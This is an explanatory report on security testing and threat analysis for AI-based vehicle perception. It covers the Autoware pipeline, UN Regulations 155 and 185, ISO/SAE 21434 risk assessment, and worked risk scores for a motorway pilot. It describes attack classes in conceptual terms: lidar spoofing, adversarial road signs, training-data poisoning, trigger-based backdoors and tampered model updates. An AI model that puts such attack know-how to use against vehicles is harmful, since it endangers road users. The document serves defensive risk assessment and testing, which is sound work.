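# Penetration testing and threat modelling for AI-based vehicle perception

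## The perception pipeline and the kinds of security test

Penetration testing is the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses and show their consequences. Threat modelling is the accompanying analysis, which produces a written account of what someone could attack, who might do it, by what route and with what result. Security teams already apply both to the locks, radios and internal networks of cars. Vehicles that assist or replace the driver add a newer target, the perception pipeline, which turns sensor signals into the list of objects, lanes, signs and positions that the driving software acts on. Much of this processing is done by machine-learned models, whose behaviour comes mostly from training data rather than from rules written by programmers. An attacker may be able to make such a model fail by putting a sticker on a road sign, without breaking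 into the car, or may corrupt the model by tampering with its training data months before the car is built.

### One cyclist, from signal to steering

Autoware is an open-source driving system. Its public *Perception component reference implementation design*, written for version 2.0.0, describes the inputs and outputs of each stage of the perception pipeline.

The perception pipeline starts with sensors. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional point cloud. A camera produces a colour image, and a radar measures distance, speed and angle. Commercial vehicles combine these sensors very differently. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar for Tesla's recent hardware, and 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi system. An attack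 that works on one of these cars may not work on the other.

Preprocessing prepares raw sensor readings for the later stages by filtering them, aligning them in time and correcting for each sensor's position on the car. According to Autoware's *Sensing component design*, the sensing stage also converts data from different vendors' sensors into common formats.

Detection then finds the cyclist in two ways at once. CenterPoint, a neural network, takes the point cloud and reports a position, a shape, a class such as "bicycle" and a score, and the software keeps objects that score at least 0.35. A simpler program removes the points that belong to the road surface or match a stored map, and groups the rest into unlabelled clusters. By default, CenterPoint covers a square that reaches 76.8 metres from the car in each direction, which includes the cyclist. An optional second network, with a finer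 grid for pedestrians and cyclists, reaches only 51.2 metres. In this default configuration the software uses camera images to read traffic lights but not to find objects, so a pattern on the cyclist's jacket that confuses camera networks would not hide the cyclist. The pattern might work in one of the several other Autoware configurations that add cameras to object detection, so a tester has to know which configuration the car runs.

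Both detectors send their lists to the tracker. The tracker predicts the current position of each object it is already tracking, matches new detections to those objects, drops old tracks and starts new ones. It gives the cyclist an identity number, estimates the cyclist's speed, and publishes its list of tracked objects ten times a second. A settings file determines how much the tracker relies on each detector. For example, a detection from the clustering program can start a new track, but the tracker does not rely on that program's measurements of size and orientation.

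Sensor fusion combines evidence from several sensors and can happen at different points in the chain. Gupta and Passerone distinguish early fusion of raw data, mid-level fusion of the features that a network extracts, and late fusion of separate decisions. Autoware's tracker uses late fusion, combining finished detections. BEVFusion, an optional detector, has a version that merges camera and lidar features inside one network. Gupta and Passerone point out that early and mid-level fusion let a disturbance in one sensor spread into the shared representation, while late fusion keeps decisions separate and easier to check against each other but loses some of the benefit of joint reasoning. The choice of fusion also affects what happens when data go missing. If one detector stops producing output, the tracker continues with its other inputs. The camera-lidar version of BEVFusion, once it has received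 one image from every camera, keeps using each camera's last image even when that image is old.

Alongside these steps, localisation works out where the car itself is. In the default setup described in Autoware's *Localization*, one program matches the lidar points to a stored map, another combines data from an inertial sensor with the vehicle's own motion data, and a filter merges the two results into an estimate of position, speed and acceleration. The car thus uses the same lidar to locate both the cyclist and itself. Other designs rely more on satellite positioning.

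Prediction receives the tracked cyclist and a map of the lanes, and outputs the paths the cyclist may take, with a probability for each. Planning receives those paths together with traffic-light states, a grid that marks blind spots, and obstacle points from the lidar. The lidar points bypass the detection network, so planning can still receive points from an object that the network misses. Planning outputs a trajectory, which in Autoware is a series of points, each with a speed and an acceleration. Control uses one controller to compute the steering from the trajectory and another to compute the speed and acceleration. A gate in Autoware then selects which command goes to the vehicle, and the car slows down or moves out to pass the cyclist.

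Some newer systems do away with these stages. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* includes a plan for a single network that takes in sensor data and puts out a trajectory. Such a network has no explicit entry for "cyclist" that a tester could inspect, and according to the plan, such networks are hard to debug and validate. The modular design is still the default, according to Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, and most of what follows assumes it, as does much of the research. For example, *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences but excluded end-to-end driving models.

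### What surrounds the model

The detection network is one of many files in the perception pipeline. Before the network is installed in a car, engineers train it on recorded drives in which people or software have labelled the objects. Training produces the weights, the numbers that determine the network's output for a given input. Calibration files record the position and angle of each sensor, and an error in one of these files misaligns the camera image with the lidar points.

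The neural network runs on a computer in the car, whose timing, power use and electromagnetic emissions can reveal the network's structure. Researchers have used such leaks to recover network designs. Messaging software carries each stage's output to the next. According to Autoware, its system runs on a widely used example, the Robot Operating System. Autoware is also designed to be extended. According to its *Perception component design*, a developer can add a detector by publishing its object list, connecting it to one of the tracker's twelve inputs and setting the trust flags. An intruder who already controlled the computer could try the same steps without altering the neural network.

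The last part is the update service, which sends new software or a new model to the vehicle over a wireless connection, known as an over-the-air update. Because the service reaches every car in a fleet, it is useful to the manufacturer and attractive to an attacker.

### Where the attacks enter

Sensor spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal that it registers as a real measurement. Zhang and colleagues describe it for lidar, radar and satellite positioning. A physical adversarial example is a real-world object or pattern designed to make a learned model give a wrong output. Authors draw the line between the two in different places. Gupta and Passerone, for example, classify fake pedestrians on an electronic display as spoofing. One way to distinguish them is by whether the sensor measured correctly. A camera records a patterned sticker correctly and the error occurs later, in detection,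 whereas a spoofed lidar reports points where there is no object. Checks on the timing or coding of laser pulses may catch the false lidar points, but no check on the camera hardware will catch the sticker.

Jamming means flooding or blinding a sensor so that it cannot take a usable measurement. A delay attack makes a pipeline stage take so long to process its input that the result arrives too late to act on. Researchers have shown delay attacks on camera and lidar perception, and Autoware's design suggests why they are plausible. Its clustering takes longer with more points and images, and the developers advise against using this clustering where processing time is critical.

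Zhang and colleagues sort attacks that start from a vehicle's surroundings into 34 categories. Twelve target the camera with printed patterns, projections or strong light, six spoof lidar, two spoof radar and two spoof satellite signals. These figures reflect what researchers have published, and camera attacks probably dominate partly because they cost less. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability an attacker needs as low for cameras (a printed patch may be enough), medium for lidar, and medium to high for radar.

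The remaining classes of attack enter the pipeline behind the sensors. Poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly. Gupta and Passerone write the poisoned set as D′ = D ∪ Δ, where D is the original data and Δ is the set of samples that the attacker injects, alters or mislabels. The attacker keeps the number of these samples within a budget, |Δ| ≤ ε, so that D′ looks enough like D to pass the checks on the data. An attacker usually needs broad access to the data to ruin the model's overall performance, but may need only a small number of samples to make it fail on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger that the attacker planted in training, such as a particular sticker on a stop sign.

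Model theft means copying a model, either by taking its files or by sending it many inputs and training an imitation on the outputs. The attacker can use the private copy to prepare other attacks, though the theft does not itself change how a car behaves. Tampering with software or updates means changing the code, weights or settings so that the vehicle runs something its manufacturer did not release.

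Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a defence against tampering. The vehicle's computer regularly calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the model weights and configuration files to reveal unauthorised changes. If the system detects a compromise, a verified backup module can take over. They tested it on the QCar, a small research vehicle, where it detected tampering with the perception software. The fingerprint check can't detect a model that was poisoned before the manufacturer released it, because the fingerprint will still match.

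### How much the attacker knows

*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues for two European Union bodies, gives the usual definitions of attacker access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully, including its parameters and sometimes its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, or has a limited set of input-output pairs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the model family but not the weights.

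White-box methods typically use the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. Without gradients, an attacker can build an attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target, which it often does between similar designs. The attacker can also query the target repeatedly and use its confidence scores, or only its final decisions, to guide the attack. The same terms apply to attacks on sensors. In radar spoofing, a white-box attacker knows the parameters of the radar's waveform, while a black-box attacker has to estimate them by observation.

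An attacker's access can change during an attack. Someone who buys the car can take its computer apart and read whatever the maker left unprotected, so a black-box test result applies only to the attacker's initial access and may overstate the design's security.

### Five kinds of test

People in the industry use the term "security test" loosely. The kinds of test below measure different things, and a manufacturer can infer little about the others from a pass in one.

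| Test | Question it answers | Example on the perception pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Does the system contain flaws that someone has already catalogued? | A tool compares the installed version of the messaging software with public lists of flaws. |
| Fuzz test | Does malformed or random input make the system crash, hang or misbehave? | A program sends the tracker thousands of broken object lists. |
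| Functional security test | Does a security function do what its specification requires? | A tester alters the weights file and watches whether the fingerprint check raises an alarm. |
| Robustness test | How much does the output worsen as the input changes? | Engineers add fog, noise or a printed pattern to recorded scenes and count the missed cyclists. |
| Penetration test | What can an attacker with a stated starting position achieve, and with what effect? | Testers who start outside the car try to make it brake for an obstacle that does not exist. |

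A scan will usually miss a model's weakness to a printed pattern, because the weakness comes from training and isn't on lists of known software flaws. Robustness tests and penetration tests overlap more, and may use the same pattern. The robustness test measures how often the pattern changes the detector's output across many scenes, while the penetration test must show that someone could put the pattern in place and that doing so would have a consequence. Both may report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack produces its defined effect. A detector's rate can't be treated as the whole vehicle's rate, because a false detection in one frame may never affect braking.

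### Who tests, and who is driving

The manufacturer builds the vehicle and is responsible for all of it, but buys much of the perception pipeline from suppliers. Tier 1 suppliers sell it complete units, such as a camera with its recognition software, and Tier 2 suppliers sell components to Tier 1. A supplier may not share its model weights and training data, in which case the manufacturer's testers have only grey-box or black-box access to that part of the car. A test laboratory carries out tests for a manufacturer or an authority. In many countries, a vehicle can go on sale only after an approval authority grants type approval, which certifies that the vehicle type meets the rules. Those rules now include UN Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity over a vehicle's whole life.

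The harm a successful attack can do depends partly on whether a person is watching the road. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may warn or briefly intervene. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises. A Level 3 system, such as Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, drives by itself under limited conditions, and the human must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system also drives only under limited conditions, but never needs a human to take over. Level 5 has no such limits. If a Level 2 car misreads a sign, an attentive driver may correct the error, but in a Level 4 robotaxi the software has to catch it.

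Specialists disagree about how to turn all this into a programme of tests. Some would base the tests on a risk analysis of each vehicle, using the threat analysis and risk assessment method in ISO/SAE 21434 to decide which attacks are worth testing. Others want every vehicle to pass the same prescribed tests, so that authorities and buyers can compare the results. Penetration testers tend to prefer starting with the running car and using what they manage to break to correct the analysis on paper. Still others think safety and security engineers should make their assessments together, because a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the people behind it whether the cause was an attacker or a fault.

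## The view that tests should follow from a risk analysis of each vehicle

A law, UN Regulation 155, and an engineering standard, ISO/SAE 21434, take the same approach to vehicle security. Under both, each manufacturer works out how attackers could harm its own vehicle, protects the vehicle in proportion to the risks, and tests whether the protection works. A United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the regulation in 2020, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International published the standard in August 2021. The regulation's requirements map closely onto the standard's, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guidance page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority.

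The main argument for this approach is that vehicles differ. A compulsory lidar-spoofing test would be pointless for a car without lidar and might not be enough for a robotaxi with four. Attacks also change, and governments cannot amend a UN regulation for every new attack that researchers publish. A manufacturer knows its own design and can repeat its analysis whenever a new attack appears. An article in the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International, published before the standard came out, described Regulation 155 as goal-oriented and warned that this freedom could lead manufacturers to waste money by preparing too much or fail to get approval by preparing too little.

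### What manufacturers and authorities must test

The consolidated *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) places the first duty to test on the manufacturer, which must carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" before type approval to verify that its security measures are effective. The regulation does not define "appropriate" or "sufficient" and does not name penetration testing. The manufacturer chooses the tests and submits documents describing them and their outcomes.

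The approval authority, or a laboratory acting for it, then tests a vehicle of the type to confirm that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. The manufacturer may take part in these tests, which cover only a sample of the measures and concentrate on risks that the manufacturer's assessment rates as high. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer's testing was inadequate or its risk assessment was not exhaustive. Authorities share their methods, criteria and minimum performance levels through a common database so that they judge manufacturers in similar ways.

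The manufacturer's duties continue after approval. It must hold a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find and treat risks, and renew the certificate every three years. Those processes must keep the risk assessment current and detect attacks on vehicles already on the road. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report what its monitoring has found and confirm that its protections still work.

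A mistake in the risk assessment can therefore weaken every later check. If the manufacturer rates a threat too low, both the manufacturer and the authority may do little testing for it. If the manufacturer overlooks a threat, it will have documented no measure against it, and a test of the documented measures will not reveal the gap. The authority would have to notice the omission when reading the assessment.

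### The threat list in Annex 5

Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must, at a minimum, consider in its risk assessment. The threats fall into seven groups: back-end servers, communication channels, update procedures, human mistakes that help an attacker, external connections, the vehicle's data and code, and weaknesses such as poor encryption or leftover debugging ports. The groups contain nearly seventy examples, and two other parts of the annex match these to countermeasures.

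The annex covers software updates well, with examples that include a forged update, software manipulated before the update process began, stolen signing keys, and an attack that stops vehicles from receiving updates. It covers perception less thoroughly. One entry covers forged messages, including satellite-positioning messages, and another covers interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors". A third covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as using a magnet to disturb a gearbox sensor.

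No entry in Regulation 155 mentions machine learning, training data or physical adversarial examples. A manufacturer could still place lidar spoofing under sensor interference, and a poisoned model under software manipulated before an update. An altered road sign is harder to place, because the attacker sends no message and does not tamper with the car's hardware or disturb the camera.

The countermeasures have a similar gap. The annex prescribes security controls on systems with remote access to counter sensor interference, but these would not stop a laser aimed at a lidar. Its suggestion to detect falsified vehicle data by comparing different sources is more useful, because a perception pipeline with several sensors can do this.

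Two general clauses partly make up for these omissions. The manufacturer must consider "any other relevant risk" beyond the list, and must find another countermeasure where the listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. A manufacturer that ignored altered signs could therefore be in breach, but an authority objecting to this would have no specific entry to cite.

Governments are already proposing additions. In April 2026, the United Kingdom proposed adding risks from companies that operate automated vehicles, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. These companies are the manufacturer's customers, so the existing duty to manage supplier risks does not cover them. In October, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system alongside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would cover subjects including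 data, model development, verification, change control and monitoring. The Dutch proposal would regulate how the manufacturer organises this work, without requiring AI tests for particular products or a new approval for every model update.

### The same approach to automated driving

UN Regulation 185, on automated driving systems, applies similar reasoning to safety. The UN forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It was not yet in force in early December 2026, because countries have six months to object under a notification that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object. This procedure takes longer than the month or so forecast in the Connected Automated Driving article.

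The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system and show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the evidence must come from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer combines this evidence in a safety case. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which discusses a companion regulation, the law firm Sidley defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market, and contrasts it with a single performance threshold.

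Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, also told the UN forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records the statement.

Governments are still working out how to assess such evidence. In papers that GlobalAutoRegs summarised that autumn, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching instructions for assessors, and Japan raised the problem of end-to-end driving models. These models are hard to inspect, and investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. A manufacturer would have difficulty arguing that it had found and treated the risks inside such a model.

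### The steps of a TARA

ISO/SAE 21434 fixes the steps of its threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) but leaves much of the detail open. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) point out in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* that the standard does not specify exactly what each rating means or how to arrive at it. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) work through the standard's own example, a headlamp system, in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*.

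The analysts first define the item, which is the system they will study. They draw its boundary and record its functions, components, connections and any assumptions about its surroundings. The headlamp item includes the power switch, the computers that control the headlamps and a camera that detects oncoming cars so that the system can dip the beam. The car's Bluetooth, mobile network and diagnostic connections lie outside the boundary, but an attacker could get in through them.

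Next, the analysts list the assets, which are anything in the item that needs protection. For each asset, they ask what would happen if it lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and write the answer as a damage scenario. One headlamp asset is the message that carries the lamp-on request. If that message loses its integrity, the lamp may go out while the car is travelling at night, and the car may hit a tree.

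A threat scenario then describes how someone could cause the damage. In the headlamp example, the attacker forges the lamp message. The analysts keep threat and damage scenarios separate because one threat can lead to several kinds of damage, and several threats can lead to the same crash.

The impact rating describes how bad the damage would be. Analysts consider safety, financial, operational and privacy consequences for road users, and rate each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. They take the safety rating from ISO 26262, the standard for accidental malfunctions.

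Analysts next look for the attack paths. In the headlamp example, the attacker enters through Bluetooth, takes over the navigation computer, passes through the gateway that separates the car's networks, and sends the forged message. Analysts can work backwards from the attacker's goal or forwards from known weaknesses. Many draw an attack tree, which has the goal at the top and the possible steps below. In the version that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, the rating comes from the easiest step if any one of several would be enough, and from the hardest if the attacker needs all of them.

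The attack feasibility rating (high, medium, low or very low) describes how easily an attacker could follow each path. The standard offers three ways to set it:

- The attack-vector method gives a higher rating the further away the attacker can be.
- The CVSS method uses part of a common scoring system for software flaws. It calculates exploitability as E = 8.22 × C × V × P × U, where C stands for the attack's complexity, V for the attack vector, P for the privileges the attacker needs and U for any action a user must take.
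- The attack-potential method adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment that the attacker needs.

The attack-potential method suits perception best. The other two deal with software and network weaknesses, according to *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, 2025). Neither has an obvious way to count the effort of designing a misleading sign or aiming a laser.

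The analysts combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest), using their own formula or matrix. If a threat scenario has several attack paths, they base the value on the most feasible one.

Finally, they decide how to treat each risk. They can avoid it by removing its source, reduce it with security controls, share it with another party or accept it. If they reduce it, they set a cybersecurity goal, such as "the car shall not act on a forged lamp message", and engineers must show that the design meets the goal. The tests follow from this analysis because testers can use the attack paths as test cases, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs note.

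### Where the threats come from

Analysts usually start from lists of known threats. Microsoft's STRIDE scheme has six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (falsely denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For each component and data flow, analysts ask which of the six could happen there. This method produces candidate threats quickly. Benyahya and colleagues ran Microsoft's threat-modelling tool on the driving computer of a planned Level 4 vehicle and got 550 threats. They removed duplicates and threats that existing controls could handle, grouped the rest, and kept 40 threat scenarios.

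STRIDE names kinds of threat but does not explain how to carry them out. Marques and colleagues therefore built a database that links STRIDE to CAPEC, a catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns run by the American non-profit MITRE. Each pattern comes with a likelihood, a required skill level and a severity, which their method uses as starting points for the feasibility and impact ratings. The severity is general, so analysts still have to consider what the component does in the car. A forged message in a headlamp system could match the same pattern as one in a music player.

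STRIDE and CAPEC come from ordinary software security, and the vehicle template that Benyahya and colleagues used with Microsoft's tool did not fully cover automated driving. Two newer catalogues help fill these gaps. MITRE ATLAS lists techniques against AI systems, including poisoned training data, stolen models and inputs designed to mislead a model. The Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Auto-ISAC), through which manufacturers and suppliers exchange security information, publishes a threat matrix for vehicles. The matrix groups attackers' techniques by purpose, from gaining entry to affecting how the vehicle behaves.

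The catalogues complement each other. For a tampered model package, STRIDE provides the category (tampering), ATLAS describes ways to corrupt the model, and the Auto-ISAC matrix helps analysts trace a route into the vehicle. STRIDE also covers false lidar signals, as spoofing. It is less useful for an altered road sign, which the camera records correctly, but ATLAS includes attacks through a model's physical surroundings. The catalogues record what people have already thought of, so an analyst who uses nothing else will miss new attacks.

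### Three threats to a motorway pilot

A hypothetical Level 3 motorway pilot drives at up to 130 km/h while the person in the driver's seat reads or watches a film. A camera reads speed-limit signs, and lidar and radar help detect obstacles. The manufacturer sends new perception models as over-the-air updates. The item extends from the sensors to the driving commands and includes the software that installs updates. The assets in this example are the speed-limit reading, the list of obstacles and the model package.

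An attacker alters a speed-limit sign at the start of roadworks so that people still read 80 but the model classifies it as 120. The car then enters the roadworks too fast. Lidar and radar can still detect people and vehicles ahead, so the analysts expect serious but probably survivable injuries and rate the safety impact as major.

In a lidar spoofing attack, someone near the road sends false returns to the sensor, and the car brakes hard for an object that does not exist. A lorry behind could hit the car at motorway speed, so the attack's impact is severe.

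An attacker tampers with a model package by breaking into the manufacturer's release system and replacing the model before the system signs it. Cars accept the signed package as genuine and install it. The new model fails to detect stationary vehicles, so the impact is again severe.

To rate feasibility, the analysts award points for the five attack-potential factors, with more points for a more demanding attack. Abouelnaga and Jakobs list the values:

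- **Elapsed time:** 0 points for up to a day, 1 for up to a week and 4 for up to a month, rising to 19 for more than six months.
- **Expertise:** 0 for a layperson, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert and 8 for several experts in different fields.
- **Knowledge of the item:** 0 for public information, 3 for restricted information that organisations share with each other, 7 for sensitive information inside one organisation and 11 for critical information that only a few people hold.
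- **Window of opportunity:** 0 for unlimited access, then 1, 4 or 10 as the attacker needs longer access or more targets.
- **Equipment:** 0 for standard equipment, 4 for specialised, 7 for custom-made and 9 for several kinds of custom-made equipment.

A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Suppose the manufacturer's matrix gives a severe impact a risk value of 2, 3, 4 or 5 as feasibility rises from very low to high, and a major impact one point less at each level.

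| | Altered sign | Spoofed lidar obstacle | Tampered model package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 21 | 23 |
| Feasibility | High | Low | Low |
| Impact | Major | Severe | Severe |
| Risk value | 4 | 3 | 3 |

These scores are illustrative, and another team might choose differently. The scores for the sign are based on the assumption that an expert designs the alteration on a publicly available model and that it also misleads the manufacturer's model. The sign stands by a public road, and the materials are ordinary. The lidar attacker needs specialised equipment, some information about the sensor and several opportunities to aim at passing cars. The attacker who tampers with the package needs no unusual equipment, but needs skills in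 network intrusion and machine learning, and inside knowledge of how the manufacturer releases models.

The wording of a threat scenario also affects its feasibility rating, because the most feasible attack path determines that rating. If the first scenario included a forged sign that looks real to everyone, almost anybody could carry it out, and feasibility would be high whatever model the car used. The example excludes such signs to examine the model's weakness.

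Knowledge of the item is often the least certain factor. The next table varies what the attacker needs to know and keeps the other scores fixed.

| Knowledge needed | Altered sign | Spoofed lidar obstacle | Tampered model package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (0) | 10, high, risk 4 | 18, medium, risk 4 | 16, medium, risk 4 |
| Restricted (3) | 13, high, risk 4 | 21, low, risk 3 | 19, medium, risk 4 |
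| Sensitive (7) | 17, medium, risk 3 | 25, very low, risk 2 | 23, low, risk 3 |
| Critical (11) | 21, low, risk 2 | 29, very low, risk 2 | 27, very low, risk 2 |

Suppose that alterations designed on public models do not mislead this manufacturer's model, so the attacker needs the model's weights. If the weights are sensitive information, the total for the sign rises from 10 to 17 and its risk value falls from 4 to 3. If only a few people can obtain them, the risk value falls to 2. The lidar threat's risk value would rise to 4 if someone published the sensor information the attacker needs, because its total would fall from 21 to 18.

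A manufacturer could thus lower the priority of the sign by assuming that its model is secret. That assumption may not hold once the car is on sale. Testers can check it by using substitute models to design alterations to the sign, then showing the altered signs to the real camera. They could also record the time and equipment this took, which would replace other guesses in the table with measurements.

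The risk values don't reflect how many vehicles each threat could affect. The sign affects only cars that pass it, while the model package could affect the whole fleet, yet the package has the lower value. On the standard's scale, a fatal crash of one car already gets the highest rating, severe, so a thousand crashes would be rated no higher. EVITA, an older method from a European research project, has an extra grade for life-threatening or fatal injuries involving several vehicles, according to Abouelnaga and Jakobs. A manufacturer could borrow this grade, since the standard lets manufacturers design their own risk matrices.

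The analysts would probably decide to reduce all three risks. The car could compare each speed-limit reading with a map, and could look for radar or camera evidence before braking hard for a lidar obstacle, though waiting for that evidence may delay braking for a real object. To protect the model package, the manufacturer could require two people to approve each release and check the model again just before signing, within the update processes that UN Regulation 156 governs. Each measure then needs a test, and a later section describes tests for these three threats.

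### How thorough the tests should be

A manufacturer can use the risk value to help decide what to test, and a cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) to decide how thoroughly to test it. CALs appear in an annex to ISO/SAE 21434, and the standard's working group is developing the idea in a separate document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025), a presentation by an engineer at the testing company HORIBA MIRA, describes the aim as giving enough confidence in the security work without unnecessary effort.

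Each cybersecurity goal gets a cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) based on the impact of the related threats and the attack vector. The technical requirements that follow from the goal inherit its CAL. When engineers assign those requirements to a component, they develop the component to the highest CAL among them. If a camera unit had one requirement with a high CAL and ten with low CALs, they would develop the whole unit to the high CAL.

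A higher CAL calls for greater breadth and depth. Breadth is the range of activities, which may include tests against requirements, fuzz tests, penetration tests and code analysis. Depth is how carefully the engineers carry them out, for example whether they derive test cases only from the written requirements or also from values at the limits of what the component accepts and from experience of likely errors. The CAL can also determine who checks the work. Under the proposal Wooderson presents, CAL1 needs no separate cybersecurity assessment. At CAL2, the assessor must come from outside the team that did the work and report to a different superior. At CAL3, the assessor must be independent of that team's whole department in management, resources and authority to approve a release.

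For the motorway pilot, the model package would probably receive the highest CAL, because the impact is severe and the attacker can work remotely. The altered sign is harder to rate, because the attacker never connects to the car and attack-vector ratings mostly describe how an attacker reaches a computer. If the analysts treated the sign as a physical attack, they might give it a low CAL even though it had the highest risk value of the three. The CAL does have the advantage of being stable, since knowledge of the model is not one of its inputs and the changes in the second table would not affect it.

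The same document introduces targeted attack feasibility, meaning how hard an attack should be once the protections are in place. A manufacturer could use it to tell a camera supplier how strong the protections must be. Wooderson expected publication in early 2026, but *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026), an entry from the German standards body DIN, still listed the document as a draft in July. A chip designer and a car manufacturer do very different tests, so it is hard to write a single definition of each level. Wooderson suggests separate profiles for vehicles, control units, software and hardware.

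### The absent driver and the reliance on experts

Penetration testers object that a TARA misses flaws in how engineers implemented a design, a claim examined in a later section. Benyahya and colleagues at the University of Geneva argue that existing TARA methods suit conventional cars and neglect the absence of human control at Levels 4 and 5. They also applied the ISO/SAE 21434 method to a real Level 4 vehicle and concluded that six of the method's seven steps depend on expert opinion.

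ISO/SAE 21434 does not require analysts to assume an attentive driver, but according to Benyahya and colleagues, its ratings do not take the automation level into account either. Analysts can still pick up the assumption from older methods and examples. Abouelnaga and Jakobs use EVITA to rate an example in which false speed limits could cause light or moderate accidents involving several vehicles. They take into account that a sensible human response could prevent these accidents. In the motorway pilot, however, the person may be watching a film and may not notice that the speed is wrong.

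A method called TARA+ addresses Level 3 by including the driver's ability to control the situation in the impact rating. Benyahya and colleagues consider the approach sound but unsuitable for Levels 4 and 5. Their own method, TARA 2.0, puts the automation level into the feasibility rating instead. It scores each of the five attack-potential factors from 0 to 3 and adds a sixth, *l*, for the automation level and the presence of a person who could intervene:

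F = t + e + k + o + q + l

The other letters stand for time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment, and a lower total means a more feasible attack. In one example, an attacker feeds false satellite-positioning data to the driving computer through the car's internal network. The attack has medium feasibility in a Level 4 vehicle with a human operator available, and would have high feasibility at Level 5.

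This makes the absence of a driver visible in the result, but an analyst who reads only the TARA 2.0 total could not tell whether an attack was easy to carry out or merely hard for a person to stop. Removing the driver makes a forged signal more likely to cause harm but no easier to forge, and TARA+ shows this more clearly by changing the impact rating.

TARA 2.0 also changes how analysts weigh privacy. In the older impact formula, as Benyahya and colleagues give it, safety and financial harm count ten times as much as operational and privacy harm. Their own formula lets analysts choose the weights. One of their attack paths could link vehicle data to a person, and its impact was negligible under the old formula but moderate under theirs. This is relevant to perception because a car's cameras record people who have not agreed to be recorded.

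TARA 2.0 adds an objectivity index for expert opinion. The index is the average of four scores between 0 and 1, which the experts give for how certain they are, whether several groups took part, whether they used measurements or automated tools, and how impartial they are. In the example, the experts gave themselves 0.5 for impartiality because they worked for manufacturers. A three-dimensional chart shows impact, feasibility and objectivity, so that a team can give priority to serious risks whose ratings it trusts.

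The index still depends on expert judgement, though it makes that judgement easier to see. The experts score their own certainty and choose the impact weights, so a team that is confident but wrong could get a high index. Benyahya and colleagues accept that several steps of their method still depend on experts and that full automation is some way off. Their evidence comes from one European project. They applied TARA 2.0 to a general design for Level 4 vehicles and compared the outcome with their earlier analysis of the real design. They found a wider range of threats with the new method, and the project's partners said the chart made it easier to set priorities. The comparison did not test whether separate teams would reach the same ratings, or whether the attacks rated as easy would be easy in practice.

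Benyahya and colleagues also review a method that adds a factor for the AI model's robustness to a TARA of a perception system. They object that this complicates the calculation, but a team can measure robustness, unlike an expert's confidence. A team could choose what to measure by using low scores on the objectivity index to find its weakest ratings. In the motorway pilot, it would be natural to start with the assumption that an attacker can mislead the sign-reading model without inside knowledge of it.

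## The view that every vehicle should pass the same prescribed tests

Under a risk-based approach, two manufacturers can rate the same threat differently and so test similar cars in different ways. Supporters of prescribed tests want a public body to write the procedures in advance and apply them to every vehicle. If every laboratory scans the same systems for the same flaws, a pass means roughly the same thing for any car, and a second laboratory can check the result by repeating the tests. UN Regulation 155 lets manufacturers choose their own tests, so prescribed tests would also give them less chance to leave out one that their car would fail.

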